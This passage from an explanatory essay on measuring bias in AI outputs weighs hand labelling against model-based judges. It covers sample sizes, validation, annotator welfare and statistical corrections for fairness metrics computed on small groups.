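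This approach has a serious weakness in a fairness evaluation. The 490 or so unflagged stories about group A would contain an average of about 0.5 demeaning stories that the model missed, and the 580 or so about group B would contain about 0.7. Most evaluations would find none, and the usual confidence interval would then be too narrow. If a stereotype causes the model to miss more demeaning stories about one group, so few examples would not reveal the difference. A large random sample is safer when missed harms are the main concern, and since using a model barely reduces the sample size needed, people may as well do all the labelling.

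### Other reasons to label by hand

With a small, fixed set of outputs, sampling saves little. If n is the number of labels that an unlimited supply would require and M is the size of the set, the evaluator needs

labels = n / (1 + n/M)

For two sets of 600 letters, a 5-point margin on the gap needs about 270 labels from each set, but a 2-point margin needs about 500. Labelling the last 100 in each set takes little extra work and eliminates the sampling error. A prediction-powered correction would help little here because few letters are left for the model to label.

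Human labels are also necessary when the model has no category for a group. A classifier that has only the labels "man" and "woman" gives no information about how many pictures show someone who looks nonbinary, so its efficiency factor for that rate is 1. Showing that a group is absent takes many labels. If people check 300 random pictures and find no such person, the true share could still be as high as about 1% (the 95% upper limit, which is roughly 3 divided by the number of pictures).

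The errors of the model that measures bias may change from one evaluated system to the next, as Fiedler found with judges of biology answers. Shen and colleagues warn that evaluations become biased or unstable when a judge performs unevenly across the outputs. The evaluator can keep using the model by drawing a new validation sample for each system, but this removes one of the main savings, and retesting the prompt may cost more than the model saves.

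Finally, a statistical correction fixes the average but not the individual labels. In the 20% example, the corrected rate for group B is right on average, but the model still wrongly flags 120 of every 1,000 stories and misses 20 that it should have flagged. These errors may not matter for a report on a chatbot. But if the outputs are letters about real job applicants, and the employer will use the labels to decide whose case to reopen, a person should read every letter.

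### When hand labelling is the wrong choice

A model becomes more attractive as the number of evaluations grows, because the evaluator pays most of the set-up cost once. In the 5-point example, ten evaluations with crowdworkers raise the break-even budget from $440 to $4,400. Manual evaluations are also hard to repeat. *EuroExec* (2026), which used expert evaluators to test language models on executive decisions, notes that another group of experts would give different scores. Once the original experts are unavailable, adding new models to the comparison would require repeating the whole study.

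Labelling can also harm the people who do it. Hakimi and colleagues cite research on psychological harm to workers who read abusive material, and point out that labelling with a model avoids this. An evaluator may reasonably accept a wider margin of error to avoid exposing annotators to thousands of hateful or violent outputs.

In some cases, human labels are no better than the model's. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) proposes checking this by leaving out each annotator in turn and comparing how well the model and that person match the remaining annotators, with an allowance for the model's lower cost. If the model does at least as well as half the annotators, the test supports using it. However, a model can pass because it shares the annotators' stereotypes, and a good overall result can hide a failure on one group.

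Hakimi and colleagues found that classifiers trained on about 25,000 model labels beat those trained on 3,800 human labels, at roughly a tenth of the cost. They still used human labels to decide which classifiers were better, and concluded that people remain essential for evaluation. Those labels were imperfect but useful, since an expert who relabelled 120 comments agreed with the crowdworkers' majority on 88.3% of them. The choice of model mattered too, since several versions flagged too many comments about border control and economic competition.

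Unell and colleagues propose a way to check a judge with few human labels. It draws several random subsets of the data and picks the one where the judge's agreement with other language models is closest to its agreement on the full dataset. People then label only that subset. This reduced the labels needed by 32.5% compared with random selection, and saved up to $1,041.67 on a medical dataset. The method deliberately accepts some statistical bias in return for a smaller typical error. That is risky in a fairness evaluation, because if the models all share a stereotype, their agreement does not indicate which outputs would reveal it.

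### What large manual studies involved

Some manual evaluations have been much larger than that of Lyu and colleagues, who labelled 6,000 images. *ViSAGe* (Jha, Prabhakaran and colleagues, 2024) studied how Stable Diffusion depicts 135 nationalities, using 15 generated pictures for each. People marked which attributes, such as "sombrero" or "poor", each picture showed. Half of the attributes were known stereotypes about that nationality and half were random. Three annotators judged each of 40,057 combinations of picture and attribute, for a total of about 120,000 judgements.

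A vendor recruited the annotators, who lived in the United States but identified with different nationalities, and paid them above market rates. The paper gives no total cost. The annotators saw five attributes at a time, so if each set took 30 seconds, the work would have taken about 200 hours, or $3,200 at Hakimi and colleagues' hourly cost. The annotators also drew boxes around the relevant parts of each picture, which would have added to the time and cost.

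On average, the stereotypical attributes were three times as likely to appear as the random ones. The overall result is based on a lot of data, but the results for individual nationalities are not. With 15 pictures, the share showing a given attribute can have a margin of error of 25 percentage points.

Jha and colleagues also tried to replace the annotators with a captioning model built on CLIP. They searched its captions for known stereotypes and selected those most distinctive of each nationality. Only about 45% of these were attributes that annotators had often marked in the pictures. The captions for pictures of Indians mentioned cows and elephants that were not necessarily there. An evaluation based on these captions would attribute stereotypes to the image generator that the captioning model had added, so the manual labels were worth having.

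Manual labels are not always so well documented. For *Hidden Bias in the Machine*, Porikli and Porikli (2025) generated 16,000 images on 160 topics with two generators and had "multiple human operators" label them for gender, race, age, body type and religion. The description of the method omits how many operators there were and how well they agreed. It lists the cues they used for gender, including broad shoulders and short hair for men and softer features and long hair for women. A person who follows such a list can mislabel a short-haired woman, as a classifier can, and may also apply their own stereotypes.

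People can't label every picture either. Masrourisaadat, Sedaghatkish and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Quality, Bias, and Performance in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, had five evaluators label 2,816 images. The evaluators marked gender as uncertain in 30% of the pictures from Stable Diffusion and 80% of those from DALL-E Mini. The paper reports that 70% of the people drawn by DALL-E Mini were men, but that figure covers only the 20% of its pictures in which the evaluators could label gender. Both generators are old, and newer ones draw faces more clearly.

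Some studies combine manual and automatic labels without a statistical correction. *A Closed-Form Solution for Debiasing Vision-Language Models with Utility Guarantees* (2026) used BLIP-2 to measure gender bias on 34 prompts, then had people inspect 2,500 pictures for the five prompts with the highest bias scores. This checks the highest scores, but if BLIP-2 missed a bias in one of the other 29 prompts, the inspection would have missed it too. Labelling a random sample of pictures from all 34 prompts by hand would have let the researchers estimate BLIP-2's errors and correct the overall result.

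### Gaps that come from small samples

A fairness metric can exaggerate a gap even when every label is correct. Lyu and colleagues' bias score counts any chance imbalance as bias, so with 20 images per prompt, a perfectly balanced generator still scores about 0.18 on average. Adding more images per prompt lowers the expected score slowly, to 0.08 with 100 images, but adding more prompts doesn't lower it.

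Small samples per prompt are common. *FairImagen* (2025) generated 12 images per prompt. With that many images, a perfectly even generator would score 0.23 on average on this metric. The inflation is much smaller for strongly skewed generators, because chance rarely reverses a large majority. The inflation matters most when an evaluator is testing whether a debiasing method has worked.

Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, show that the same problem affects many common measures of disparity, including the difference between the best-treated and worst-treated groups. For the variance between groups, they give a simple correction:

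corrected variance = variance of the observed rates − average sampling variance of those rates

For the even generator, each prompt's share of women has a sampling variance of 0.5 × 0.5 / 20, or 0.0125. The observed shares would have a standard deviation of about 11 points, as if the generator favoured women for some jobs and men for others. Subtracting 0.0125 brings the expected variance to zero. This variance measures differences between prompts, so it would also be zero for a generator that drew 90% men for every prompt. To measure distance from an even split, the evaluator can average the squared differences from 50% and subtract the sampling variance in the same way.

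Confidence intervals need a further correction. Evaluators often use the bootstrap, which repeatedly redraws the data at random and recalculates the result. Each redraw adds more chance variation, so subtracting the sampling variance once is not enough. Lum and colleagues simulated 5,000 people in 100 groups, with a model that was equally accurate for every group. The usual 95% bootstrap intervals never contained the true variance of zero, even after the simple correction. When they also subtracted the variation added by the bootstrap, the intervals contained it more than 99% of the time.

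The correction can change whether a difference between groups is statistically significant. Lum and colleagues trained a model on US census data to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year. Its true positive rate seemed to differ significantly between racial groups and between age groups, but the corrected intervals included zero. The oldest age group made up only 0.1% of the test data, or about 15 people.

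Another response is to leave out very small groups. In one test with COMPAS data, *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) found the largest possible difference in error rates between groups, 1.000. Dropping groups with fewer than 30 records, which together contained only 8 of the 1,235 people, reduced the difference to 0.296. The lower figure describes the model better, but as Lum and colleagues point out, dropping small groups can further marginalise people already marginalised.

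Briscoe, Kepler and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Accountability in Small Data*, keep small groups in the evaluation and test whether their results are unusual for their size. Suppose a model is right 75% of the time for a large reference group and 80% of the time for a group of 100 people. If the true accuracy were 75% for both, a group of 100 would score 80% or lower about 90% of the time, so the difference could easily be chance. They also suggest stabilising a small group's results by using information from other groups, though this can hide a real gap by pulling the group's result towards everyone else's.

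None of these corrections replaces the missing data. In *Can I Trust My Fairness Metric?*, Ji, Smyth and Steyvers (2020) consider a classifier with true positive rates of 95% and 90% for two groups. The smaller group makes up a fifth of the data, and a fifth of the cases in each group are positive, so only one case in 25 is a positive from the smaller group. The evaluator therefore needs at least 96,000 labelled cases to have a 95% chance of measuring the 5-point gap to within one point. Sampling the two groups equally would reduce this to about 53,000.

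On real datasets, Ji and colleagues found that estimates from 50 to 200 labels were often two or three times too large, or had the wrong sign. They reduced the error by using the labelled cases to learn how the classifier's confidence relates to its accuracy in each group, then applying that relationship to unlabelled cases. Their method also shares information across groups, so with very few labels, a small group's result depends partly on how the classifier behaves for people in other groups.
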